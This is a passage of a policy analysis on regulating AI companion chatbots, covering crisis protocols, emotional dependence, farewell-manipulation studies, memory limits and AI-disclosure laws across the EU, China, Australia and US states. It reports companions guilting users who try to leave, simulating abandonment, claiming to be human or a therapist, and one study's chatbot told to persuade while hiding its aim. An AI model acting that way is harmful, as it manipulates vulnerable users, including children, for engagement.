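Evidence from users suggests that many never see a referral. Healthier Colorado (2026), a health campaign group, cites a nationally representative study in *JAMA Network Open*, which found that more than 40% of young Americans who had turned to generative AI for mental health advice had never been directed to professional help or crisis resources. This figure does not measure how often crisis protocols fail, because many of these users were probably asking about everyday stress and did not need a crisis line.

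### Long conversations

Crisis protocols are hardest to maintain in long conversations, which companion chatbots are designed to have. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken as a conversation grew. ChatGPT might suggest a helpline when a user first mentioned suicide, but after many more messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. The company also began work on carrying warnings over between chats, so that ChatGPT would still respond appropriately if a user expressed suicidal intent and then opened a new conversation.

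Two months later OpenAI reported that its newest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations. It tested them on realistic scenarios, again chosen because they were likely to cause failures. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI did not publish the conversations, so outsiders cannot check how long they were or whether they resembled months of nightly talks with a companion. The 2026 finding that GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions somewhat more often after 100 extra messages suggests that newer models still become somewhat less reliable as conversations grow longer.

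One remedy is to switch models mid-conversation. In September 2025 OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before replying. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports the company's claim that this model applied safety guidelines more consistently. A small companion app that rents a single model from another firm may not have a safer one to switch to. It could still run a separate detector on each message and display the helpline outside the character's dialogue, where a long role-play could not affect it.

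### Fear of exposure

People may stop confiding in a chatbot if they know that it can alert their family or the police. Some talk to it because they can't tell anyone they know. A JAMA study that Just Security cites found that nearly one in five American adolescents and young adults had used chatbots for mental health advice, and 91.7% of those found the advice helpful. Advice that feels helpful may not improve a user's health, but if alerts drove these users away, some would lose the only support they had asked for. They might also move to an app with no crisis protocol.

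An alert can also put a user in danger at home. A teenager may be in despair because a parent hits him, or because he is gay and his family would throw him out if they knew. A message to his parents could make things worse, even if the detector was right about his state of mind. eSafety's survey found that companion use was more common among teenagers who were not heterosexual, which makes this risk realistic. Adults face a similar problem if the emergency contact they named years ago is a partner who has since become violent. China's Article 13 requires providers to protect users' privacy, but it makes no exception for a guardian or contact who is the source of the danger.

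Supporters of alerts reply that saving a life matters more than confidentiality. Therapists and school counsellors also break confidentiality when a life is in immediate danger, and they usually explain this at the start. Parents often don't know that their child is in danger, and only someone nearby can stay with a person through the night. A helpline link helps only if the user calls, and a person in deep despair may not.

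This reply justifies contacting someone in rare and urgent cases, but not automatic alerts. Most of the danger at home depends on whom the provider contacts and what it tells them. Adults could choose a trusted contact in advance, an option OpenAI announced in September 2025, and change that contact whenever they liked. Minors could name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, for a reviewer to contact if the conversation suggested that a parent was the problem. The provider could tell the contact that the user may be in danger and needs company tonight, without repeating what the user wrote about their sexuality or family.

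Providers should also tell users about these limits before a crisis, in plain words, as a counsellor would. Oregon requires providers to publish the protocol, which is a start, but few people in distress will look for it on a company's website. Colorado's draft goes a little further and would have providers explain to the state in what circumstances they contact the police and what safeguards apply to that decision. Neither sets a minimum standard of evidence for contacting anyone, so an American provider could still call the police based on a single automated alert.

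## Emotional dependence and manipulative engagement

Emotional dependence can develop without any message dangerous enough to trigger a crisis protocol. Suppose a 13-year-old girl tells her companion chatbot that nobody sat with her at lunch. The next day, it greets her by recalling how lonely she was and saying it missed her. When she says she has to go to dinner, it replies, "Already? I hate it when you leave me." Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, gives a similar example and points out that none of the messages looks harmful alone. Over weeks or months, though, such messages may lead a child to rely on the chatbot at the expense of other people.

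### Attachment, habit, dependence and addiction

Attachment is an emotional bond, such as when a girl looks forward to talking to her AI companion and would be upset to lose it. A habit is something she does on cue without much thought, such as opening the app whenever she gets into bed. Dependence means she relies on the companion so heavily that it harms her or crowds out her friends and family. Addiction is a clinical concept and implies that she has lost control of her use and continues despite the harm.

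The World Health Organization has no diagnosis for addiction to chatbots, so there is no established medical test for applying a law that prohibits such "addiction", as China's does. The closest official diagnosis is the WHO's gaming disorder, which requires impaired control over gaming, giving it priority over other activities, and continuing despite negative consequences, normally for at least a year.

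Attachment to a chatbot is not a disorder. Fraser and colleagues compare it to the strong bonds people keep up by letter or telephone in long-distance relationships. Users generally know that the chatbot is not a person, and it often adds to their human relationships rather than replacing them. Many people start with a practical task and gradually turn to personal matters. Time spent is a poor guide to dependence, because a housebound man who talks to a companion for two hours a day may still see everyone he used to see, while a teenager who talks to one for twenty minutes may have stopped calling her only friend.

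The line between persuasion and manipulation is also hard to draw. Persuasion offers a reason that the user can weigh, for example that she will feel better after eating with her family. The companion's complaint about her leaving instead makes her feel obligated to something that will not be lonely while she is gone. An emotional appeal can be legitimate, as when a chatbot tells a despairing user that her sister would miss her, which is true and said for her benefit. An appeal becomes manipulative when it relies on a falsehood or on the user's vulnerability, and it is worse if it mainly benefits the company.

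Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), an interview with the Chinese governance researcher Xin Yanyan, describes how emotional dependence and manipulative engagement may reinforce each other. As users confide more, the chatbot can identify their emotional vulnerabilities more accurately and use them to prolong the conversation, which leads users to confide still more. The simulated relationship also lacks the conflict of a real one, so nothing in it corrects users' views of themselves. The mechanism is plausible, but Xin offers no new data on how often it occurs.

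### The European tests

Fraser and colleagues distinguish rules that block harmful output from "relational" rules, which address unhealthy relationships between users and chatbots. The EU has few relational rules. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service in May, found no EU framework specific to AI companions, although the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and data protection law may apply to them.

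The AI Act's ban on manipulation protects adults as well as children. A regulator has to prove that all of its conditions are met. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person must then make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

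The companion's reply to the girl might well count as a manipulative technique, but being late for dinner is not significant harm. The Act's explanatory recitals allow for harm that accumulates over time, so a regulator could rely on months of such replies. It would need evidence that she had become isolated and that the replies had contributed. This would be hard to prove for one child, and the companion could keep objecting when she leaves while the regulator gathered evidence.

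The proposed KIDS Act sets a lower threshold. Under Article 14, providers of AI companions and general conversational chatbots that minors can access would have to avoid features and behaviour that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". A regulator would not have to show that a particular child had become dependent or suffered serious harm. Providers would have to assess the risk before launch and monitor it afterwards.

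Politicians have described the proposal more broadly than its text supports. Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors. Roeingh reads Article 14 as targeting the design choices that turn companionship into dependence, while leaving companionship itself lawful. On that reading, a warm chatbot could still comfort the girl on Monday, but its complaint on Tuesday would be harder to justify.

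Roeingh also identifies a gap in Article 14, which does not expressly address training. Consistently sympathetic and agreeable replies can make a chatbot feel like a friend even if it never calls itself one, and these replies come partly from training. A provider could remove every scripted "I missed you" and still keep a model that had learned from users' ratings to write something similar.

The proposal would also bar social networks, video platforms and games from automatically switching on built-in chatbots for minors, displaying them prominently to minors or encouraging minors to use them. Opting out would have to be easy.

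### Australia, China and the American states

Australia's amendment sets a two-part test. Under the wording the House passed in October, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, a chatbot meets the test only if it imitates an emotionally intimate bond and also encourages a child to depend on it "in place of human relationships". According to Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms*, the legislation Parliament passed in November includes specific obligations to protect under-18s from harmful material.

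The words "in place of human relationships" considerably narrow the amendment. When the companion says "I missed you", it simulates intimacy but does not ask the girl to give anyone up. Its complaint about dinner comes closer to meeting the condition, since it puts the companion in competition with a family meal. One such reply would probably not establish that the chatbot fosters dependence in place of human relationships, but several months of logs showing similar replies every evening might. The Australian wording is narrower than the EU's proposal because it leaves out a child who depends heavily on a chatbot but keeps all her friends.

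China's Article 8 protects users of every age. It bans catering to users in ways that induce dependence or damage their real relationships. According to Just Security, it also bans using emotional manipulation to push users into decisions that harm their interests. The second ban covers decisions about money as well as time. A companion that tells a widower it will forget him unless he buys the premium plan could violate this ban even if he is not emotionally dependent.

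Article 10 requires warnings about overdependence and guidance on emotional boundaries. If a provider detects that a user has become too dependent, it must display a prominent warning. But the safety assessment that providers file with regulators has no separate category for dependence. Just Security expects dependence to show up there only indirectly, for example in data on how long people use the service. The main compliance document therefore does not require providers to measure the dependence they must prevent. The measures also encourage companionship services for elderly people, as Xin notes, so the authorities evidently think that providers can offer companionship without causing dependence.

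From 1 January 2027, laws in Oregon and Washington prohibit specific manipulative techniques, but only when used on minors. These include reward loops and messages that simulate abandonment. A reward loop gives users small rewards for continuing or returning, often unpredictably, as a slot machine does. The companion's "I hate it when you leave me" is almost a textbook case of simulated abandonment, and nobody would need to investigate whether the girl had become dependent.

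New York's 2026 law has a much longer list. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, counts 12 broad categories of unsafe features. The New York State Senate text prohibits emotional appeals and output suggesting that the chatbot "experiences human emotions" or has a personal relationship with the user. It also bars chatbots from encouraging users to keep the conversations secret or isolate themselves. The attorney general can add other features that simulate companionship. According to *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026), the sponsor's memo mentions chatbots that make young users feel guilty for leaving by simulating sadness.

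Although the New York law is about minors, it also affects adults. A provider may offer the listed features only to users whose age it has checked by an approved method, so an adult who has not passed a check gets the same restricted chatbot as a child. California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, similarly requires providers either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). Governor Newsom signed the bill on 10 September 2026.

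Just Security finds that American adults who have proved their age are not covered by any dedicated statute comparable to China's general rule. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit the chatbots' effects on young people. Nearly a year later, the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action.

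The table applies each test to the three things the companion did. The answers are interpretations, and several depend on terms that no court has yet considered.

| Law | Recalling her loneliness | "I missed you" | Objecting when she leaves | Protects adults too? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU's AI Act | Not covered alone | Not covered alone | Covered only as part of a pattern that causes significant harm | Yes |
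| EU's KIDS Act (proposal) | Prohibited unless safety requires it | Covered if likely to create dependence | Probably covered | No |
| Australia's duty of care (not yet in force) | Not covered alone | Simulated intimacy, but needs the second part | Evidence of fostering dependence | Not under this amendment |
| China's companion measures | Not covered alone | Covered if it helps to induce dependence | Probably covered | Yes |
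| Oregon and Washington (from 2027) | Probably not covered | Unclear | Covered | No |
| New York's 2026 law (from 2027) | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited | Only adults who have not passed an age check |

### What happens when users say goodbye

The companion's objection to a user leaving is the easiest of the three to study, because it comes at a predictable moment. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp tested how six popular apps respond to a farewell. In 200 conversations on each app, a language model playing a user chatted for a while and then said goodbye. The researchers counted the replies that used an emotional tactic to delay the departure.

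| App | Farewells that met a manipulative reply |
| --- | --- |
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The tactics included making the user feel guilty, hinting at something the user would miss, ignoring the goodbye, and role-playing physical restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm. Excluding Flourish, an average of 37.4% of goodbyes drew one of these tactics. At that rate, someone who said goodbye once a day would get about 11 such replies a month.

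Flourish, a wellness app, gave no manipulative replies in 200 attempts, so its true rate in these conditions was probably below 1.5%. This shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them. Chai's low rate is more surprising because its developers had tuned the chatbot to keep people talking. An app can evidently hold users' attention without objecting when they leave, so a low score in this test does not rule out other forms of manipulative engagement.

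The researchers then ran experiments in which 3,300 American adults talked to a chatbot, said goodbye and received either a neutral reply or one of the manipulative ones. The manipulative replies raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The multiple is large partly because few people keep chatting after a neutral reply. Curiosity and anger explained the effect, but enjoyment did not. Some of the extra messages came from people who were annoyed or felt they had to answer.

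Because participants were randomly assigned to receive different replies, these experiments are strong evidence that the wording of a farewell causes people to stay longer. They do not show that it makes anyone dependent. Testing that would require following people for months. The participants were also adults who had only just started using the chatbot. The girl, who has confided in hers, might find it harder to leave than they did.

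In the last experiment, participants who received manipulative farewells were more likely to feel manipulated and to intend to stop using the app, which gives companies a reason for restraint. But needy and coercive language provoked the strongest reactions, so competition may push companies towards subtler tactics, such as having the companion hint that it has a secret to tell tomorrow. The hint does not look like pressure, and a law that prohibits only simulated abandonment might not cover it.

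Exit rules need one exception, for the user's safety. If a user writes "goodbye" and means that she intends to die, the chatbot should ask whether she is safe and offer help, even though that prolongs the conversation. A statute can allow this by permitting delay only for that purpose.

### Do companions relieve loneliness or deepen it?

The same lead researcher has produced some of the best evidence in companions' favour. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2025) found that talking to a companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person and more than watching YouTube videos. Participants who used a companion daily for a week felt less lonely after their sessions throughout that period. Feeling heard appeared to explain much of the benefit. The experiments support the claim that companions cause short-term relief, but a week is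 too short to show whether users later put less effort into seeing friends.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Cathy Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI, reports the best-known longer trial. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice with personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

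The first analysis suggested that voice had some advantages over text, but that these faded among heavy users. The revised paper reports no significant effects from the assigned voices or topics. In every group, people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable.

The trial cannot show that heavy use causes loneliness, although news coverage often treats it as proof. The researchers randomised the voice and the topic, but participants chose how long to talk. A breakup during the trial, for example, could have made someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to ChatGPT. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether participants would have been better or worse off without one. It tested a general-purpose assistant rather than a companion chatbot designed to express attachment to its users.

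Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested cause and effect more directly in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They altered a language model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking, and randomly assigned these versions in trials with 3,532 people, some of whom used them for a month. The moderately relationship-seeking versions created the most attachment. Participants showed signs of still wanting the chatbot's company, but a month of use did not discernibly improve their psychological or social health.

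This is better evidence that design affects attachment, because the researchers controlled the design. It also complicates regulation. If moderate warmth produces the strongest attachment, a company that tones down an effusive companion to comply with a rule could make it harder for users to give up. The absence of a benefit after a month is not evidence of harm. Attachment without improvement may be a poor use of time, as watching television can be.

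Other studies describe who might be at risk without showing why. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) found that a small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of emotional conversations. OpenAI later estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Just Security cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors in which over 20% tended to depend on AI instead of thinking for themselves, and a similar share preferred chatting only with AI to talking to real people. Loneliness could equally be a cause or a result of that preference.

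There is good evidence that companions can ease loneliness for an hour and that some farewell messages keep people online after they meant to leave. The evidence on whether months of use make an otherwise healthy person dependent is much weaker. There is almost no such evidence for children, because these trials recruited adults. A convincing study would randomly give some teenagers a companion that never objects to goodbyes or claims to miss them, give others the usual version, and follow both groups for a year. Ethics committees might refuse to assign a child to the manipulative version, but companies that already run trials on thousands of users could compare their current product with a safer one.

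### Rules on memory

Article 14 of the proposed KIDS Act would bar chatbots from using information from a minor's previous interactions, or analysis derived from them, in later conversations unless necessary for safety. The inclusion of analysis matters because companion software often condenses old conversations into a profile of the user. A provider could not avoid the rule by deleting a girl's messages and using a saved note that she is lonely and responds well to affection.

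According to Roeingh, recital 32 of the proposal gives two reasons for limiting persistent memory. It lets a system accumulate sensitive information, and it can reinforce harmful patterns over time. Memory also makes a chatbot seem like someone who knows the user. It is less clear how strict the limit would be, because Roeingh calls it a default in one place and a prohibition in another. If it is only a default, a teenager could turn memory back on, and those most attached to a companion would have the strongest reason to do so.

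The safety exception exists because forgetting can be dangerous. In Roeingh's example, a child mentions suicidal thoughts one evening and returns the next day. A chatbot with no record of the first conversation might treat "I'm just tired of everything" as a complaint about homework.

Deciding what counts as safety is difficult. The girl's loneliness could be an early sign of depression, and a provider might argue that it has to remember every sad remark in case one turns out to matter. The safety exception would then let a companion keep the confidences that make it feel most intimate. A better design would keep warning signs in a separate record that only the safety software can read. If the girl mentioned self-harm on Monday, this software could make the crisis detector more sensitive on Tuesday, or have the app show a helpline, but the character could not use the record to bring up her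 remark affectionately. The record could also expire after a set period.

New York's ban on using what a minor confided in an earlier session, or more than 12 hours ago, has no safety exception. The law does not define a session. If closing the app ends a session, and a boy writes that he has taken an overdose, closes the app and reopens it ten minutes later, the chatbot could not use what he had told it.

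Brinsa relays an example from the Future of Privacy Forum in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar that contains peanuts. The law may prevent the chatbot from using the earlier conversation to warn her. It restricts using such information but not storing it, so a provider could argue that a separate safety system may still consult it. But the law also prohibits any design feature that uses the information during an interaction, with no exception for benevolent purposes. The attorney general can issue rules to carry out the law and should clarify this point before a provider removes a useful safeguard out of caution.

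New York's rule is milder in another respect. It covers only health and personal matters, so an assistant could remember that a pupil struggles with fractions. The European limit, as Roeingh describes it, covers information from previous interactions in general, so a teenager who uses a chatbot for revision might have to explain every day which chapters she had finished. Remembering these details doesn't make the chatbot seem like a friend, so this part of the European limit hinders learning with little obvious benefit. Neither the farewell experiments nor the MIT trial isolated the effect of memory, so legislators are relying mainly on a reasonable account of how companions work.

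### Is dependence too vague to regulate?

Critics have a serious case, because penalties require fair notice of what the law forbids and nobody has identified the point at which attachment becomes dependence. Just Security, which supports regulation, concedes that what harmlessly comforts one person can make another dependent. The same chatbot may also affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. The European proposal would require providers to predict before launch whether their designs are likely to cause dependence, which may take months to develop and which researchers have no agreed way to measure.

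Uncertainty also has drawbacks for users. Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, calls New York's law deeply flawed and argues that it could force companies to restrict tutoring and homework help, and that its vague language raises First Amendment problems. ITIF warns of moral panic and wants rules to target documented harms. Long-term dependence caused by chatbot design is not yet a well-documented harm, based on the evidence from the trials.

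The wording of the New York law supports these critics' concerns. The Future of Privacy Forum asks what would happen if a chatbot told a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." That remark could count as encouragement or as prohibited flattery, and it might also imply that the chatbot has feelings. The law applies to features that produce such output "at any point" in an interaction and does not expressly require a pattern, so a single unexpected sentence might be enough for a penalty. A cautious company would therefore make its chatbot distant with every child, including one who has just disclosed abuse.

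A law can regulate what the provider does without diagnosing the user. It is easy to check whether the companion objected when the girl said goodbye, even if it is hard to tell whether she is dependent. An inspector could repeat the 200-farewell test on any app in a day or two and compare the result with Flourish's. A ban on guilt, false distress and invented urgency when a user tries to leave gives providers clear notice. It is worth having for adults too, because they lose nothing of value when a chatbot lets them leave. Oregon and Washington have the right kind of rule but limit it to minors.

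Providers can also measure dependence better than the critics suggest. OpenAI tests its models for emotional reliance, which it describes as signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real relationships, well-being or obligations. In its October 2025 tests on difficult conversations, an updated GPT-5 met the company's standard 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous version. Because the company wrote the standard and chose the conversations, the results are weak evidence of how many users are better off. But they do show that a provider can test for emotional reliance and change its product in response.

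A list of forbidden tactics will still miss much of what worries legislators. The girl could become dependent on a companion that never objects to her leaving, simply because it is patient, affectionate and available at three in the morning. Only a broader standard such as the EU's covers that case, and it would work better as a duty to test and monitor the product than as a basis for punishing individual replies. A regulator could ask whether heavy users see their friends less after a design change and, if so, whether the company kept the change. California's SB 1119 is closer to this approach because it calls for reasonable measures, risk assessments and independent audits. Brinsa notes that New York offers companies no comparable process.

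The European proposal weakens its own version of that duty by exempting micro and small enterprises from monitoring after launch. EU law generally counts a company as small if it has fewer than 50 employees and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. Nomi had seven employees when eSafety questioned it. Some companies whose apps offer little besides emotional attachment could therefore stop checking for dependence at launch, before any user could have developed it.

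## Notices that the user is talking to a machine

The simplest legal response to emotional dependence is a message on the screen. All twelve American companion laws require a notice that the chatbot is an AI, and so do the EU and China. People often confuse this duty with two others. Some laws forbid a chatbot to claim that it is human or a licensed therapist, and some require the provider to remind users to take a break. An app that displays "This is an AI" while its character claims to be a human nurse has given the notice but made a false claim. An app that gives the notice and makes no false claims may still leave a user unaware of how late it is if it sends no break reminders.

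### When each law requires a message

| Law | Notice that it is an AI | Ban on claiming to be human | Reminder about time or breaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York's 2025 law | At the start and every three hours | None | None |
| California's SB 243 | If a reasonable person would be misled, and always for known minors | None | Every three hours, for known minors |
| Washington (from 2027) | At the start and every three hours, or every hour for minors | Yes, for all users | None |
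| China's companion measures | For all users, with an extra pop-up for signs of overdependence | Not stated | Every two hours of continuous use |
| EU's AI Act | By the first interaction, unless it is obvious | Not stated | None |

The New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025) requires providers to tell users, in speech or writing, that they are not communicating with a human. The notice must appear when an interaction begins, but not more than once a day, and again at least every three hours if the interaction continues. Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* points out that the law does not define when one interaction ends and another begins. A user who stops for dinner after two and a half hours may restart the three-hour count.

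The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a notice for adults only if a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human, so a clearly labelled app may not have to give adults any further notice. Users known to be minors must always get a notice, as well as a reminder every three hours that suggests a break and repeats that the chatbot is not human. The provider must send this reminder "by default", which suggests that someone may turn it off, but the law does not specify who.

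Washington's law requires providers to disclose in all contexts that the user is talking to a machine, whether or not anyone might be fooled. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) describes this as a step beyond California's law. Providers must give the notice hourly when they know the user is a minor or direct the chatbot at minors. The law also restricts statements that discourage minors from taking breaks, but it does not require providers to suggest breaks.

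Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to notify users that they are dealing with an AI no later than the first interaction, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Providers do not have to repeat the notice. Fraser and colleagues mention no comparable duty in Australia's code, and the UK's Online Safety Act has none.

In China, Article 18 of the companion measures requires a general notice, a prominent pop-up for users who show signs of overdependence or addiction, and a time reminder after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins lists the two-hour reminder among the duties triggered by signs of dependence, but in City-Yuwa's translation of the full text, it applies to every user. The December 2025 draft would also have required a pop-up at first use and each new login, according to GMT8 Press' *Cyberspace Administration* (2025),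 but the final text dropped this.

If a provider knows that a user is 15 and she talks to her companion chatbot for three and a half hours without stopping, she would see four AI notices in Washington, two in New York and at most one in the EU. In California she would get the initial disclosure and one combined reminder. In China she would get the general notice and one reminder about time, and the app's mode for minors must also offer time limits and periodic reminders of reality.

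If she instead talks for 50 minutes every night, she spends about 300 hours a year with the companion but never reaches even Washington's one-hour limit. Neither California's break reminder nor China's two-hour reminder would appear. These rules can interrupt an unusually long conversation, but a nightly habit is more typical of someone who relies on a companion. A reminder based on total use over a week would reach her.

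### Claims to be human

From January 2027, the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) will require reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human, including when the user asks. The measures must also prevent any output that "refutes or conflicts with" the AI notice. A persona instructed never to admit that it is an AI would be hard to reconcile with this rule.

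Role-play is a harder case. If a detective in a user's story complains that he slept badly, the remark conflicts with the notice on a literal reading, because software does not sleep. The law has no exception for fiction, although the words "reasonable measures" probably leave some room for it. A sensible provider would let the character make such remarks but have the chatbot answer truthfully if the user seriously asked whether they were talking to a person. A regulator could check this easily by asking the question a few hundred times in different ways.

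California and the EU deal indirectly with chatbots' false claims to be human. If a chatbot insists it is human, a reasonable person is more likely to believe it, so the provider then has to display a notice. The user may then see a notice from the app that contradicts a character she trusts.

Washington's ban also does not cover chatbots' claims to be conscious, which are common in chat logs from delusional spirals. A chatbot that tells an adult "I am an AI, and I have come alive because of you" has not claimed to be human. New York's 2026 ban on output that suggests human emotions applies more directly to such statements, but mainly when the user is a minor.

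### Claims to be a therapist

A notice that a chatbot is an AI does not correct a false claim about its qualifications. A user who knows that "Dr Maya" is software may still believe that a clinic designed it or that a psychologist reviews the conversations, and may therefore delay seeing a real therapist. This mistake is hard for users to notice on their own, because a fluent, sympathetic reply does not show whether anyone qualified was involved.

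Several of the twelve companion laws therefore prohibit providers from programming or permitting a chatbot to present itself as a mental health professional, according to Tobey and colleagues. Because these laws also cover "permitting", a provider cannot excuse itself by saying that a user wrote the character. Colorado extends the restriction to other licensed professions, including dietitians and lawyers.

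The separate state laws on mental health chatbots differ. Utah allows such chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI. Nevada prohibits companies from presenting an AI system as able to provide mental health care. Illinois prohibits AI therapy itself but lets licensed professionals use AI for supporting tasks such as record-keeping. Connecticut counts "offering mental health services" among the foreseeable capabilities that make a companion chatbot off limits to minors, with narrow exceptions, a provision that Tobey and colleagues call unique.

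A rule against chatbots claiming professional credentials is easier to apply than a rule against chatbots providing therapy. "I am a licensed psychologist" is false whenever a chatbot writes it, but a companion chatbot that asks a grieving man how he is sleeping could be offering therapy or ordinary kindness. A broad ban on therapy may lead providers to block both.

### Do people become attached because they forget?

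The argument for repeated notices is that they may keep users from becoming emotionally attached to chatbots. Washington's legislature found that companion chatbots may blur the distinction between human and artificial interaction for minors, which could lead to emotional dependency. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* (2025), New York legislator Alex Bores said that users know they are talking to an AI but start to treat it as human, and that a reminder interrupts the process of developing feelings for it.

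There is little support for the idea that users who respond emotionally to chatbots are simply mistaken about what they are talking to. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum saw users respond socially to his very basic chatbot Eliza, a reaction now called the Eliza effect. Fraser and colleagues argue that people can have intense feelings for a chatbot while fully aware that it is neither human nor conscious. Some deliberately let themselves experience it as human-like because this makes the conversation more rewarding, much as a reader can cry over a character in a novel. These users already know they are talking to a machine, so a notice gives them no new information.

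Users can also become attached to a companion while knowing that it is a machine. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) draws on attachment theory, which holds that people become attached to a partner they perceive as safe and reliable. Unlike most human friends, a companion is available at any hour, and users need not worry about annoying it. It also costs little or nothing.

Bores's version is harder to dismiss because it concerns what users have in mind during a conversation rather than what they believe. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) offers some indirect support. It assigned 183 people to use Replika or play word games for three weeks. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on their social lives, but the people who saw it as more human-like reported larger effects on their relationships. They also tended to have a stronger desire for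 social connection, which might explain both how they saw the chatbot and the effects they reported. The study did not test whether reminders would make the chatbot seem less human or change its effects.

### What experiments on labels have found

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports the closest test of an Article 50 notice. In late July 2026, 1,500 British adults each discussed a policy issue with a chatbot instructed to persuade them and hide that aim. One group saw no label. Another saw a prominent card with an AI label before the chat and a banner throughout it. For a third group, the card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal.

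| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, in points out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| No label | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label did not meaningfully change how much the chatbot persuaded people, how warmly they felt about it, or how manipulative they found it. Of the people shown the label, 97.8% recalled it afterwards, so the result can't be explained by people overlooking it. The most likely explanation is that people already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, 98% to 99% said they had talked to one, and 29.5% of those who saw no label wrongly remembered seeing one.

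Participants had not known the chatbot's instructions, and reading them cut its influence by about half. Those who read them also rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative, yet they wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no label.

The experiment's conversations about policy lasted two to six turns, so it cannot show how a reminder affects someone who has confided in a companion for a year. It also tested a constant banner rather than a message that interrupts the user every few hours. Still, in the sycophancy experiments by Cheng and colleagues, labeling a reply as AI did not weaken its influence either.

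There is very little direct evidence on how these notices affect users of companion chatbots. No published trial appears to have compared users who received AI notices or break reminders with users who received neither, and measured their use, attachment or distress over the following months. Legislators have set intervals of one, two and three hours without evidence that any one works better than the others.

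### Could a reminder hurt?

The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminding users they are talking to a chatbot could harm them. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their February 2026 opinion paper. They write that someone who feels isolated may feel even more alone when a pop-up reminds them that their one source of support is not a person. They also argue that a reminder could strengthen attachment. People often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them, and confiding makes them feel closer to it.

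The argument about distress is more convincing. If users already know that the companion is a machine, another notice is unlikely to make them confide much more or less. But being reminded of something they already know can still upset them, as a widow can be upset when someone mentions her loss during a pleasant evening. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), a study of posts by Character.AI users, describes a user whose chatbot claimed to be "real". The claim made the user want it to be true, and knowing that it wasn't then distressed them. About a fifth of the posts showed emotional attachment, although people who post about their companions may be more attached than those who don't.

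That case is also an argument for preventing characters from claiming to be real. If a character insists it is real and a pop-up then contradicts it, the user may suffer more than if the character had never made the claim.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's most serious warning is that a reminder could lead someone to think of dying in order to join the chatbot. They cite a young person's final message, which expressed such a wish. They present no trial, and one message cannot show that reminders cause such thoughts, but it is a reason to time notices carefully. China's extra pop-up goes to users who seem overdependent, who probably face the greatest risk of this, and no one has tested whether it helps or harms them.

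New York, California and Washington require a notice at least every three hours, or every hour for minors in Washington, so one may come due while a user is describing suicidal thoughts. None of the three provisions makes an exception for this situation. Because these intervals are maximums, a provider can send a notice early, during a calmer part of the conversation, but cannot delay it. A better rule would let the provider give a crisis referral at the scheduled time and postpone the notice until the danger has passed.

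### What notices can achieve

An opening notice is worth requiring even if it helps only a few people. Young children, people with dementia, and anyone who hears a realistic voice on the telephone may not realize they are talking to a machine. The adults in the label experiment knew they were using a chatbot, so their results are weak evidence about these groups. The notice takes almost no effort to add and gives users a fact they are entitled to. Answering truthfully when a user asks is just as easy, and it informs her when she wants to know.

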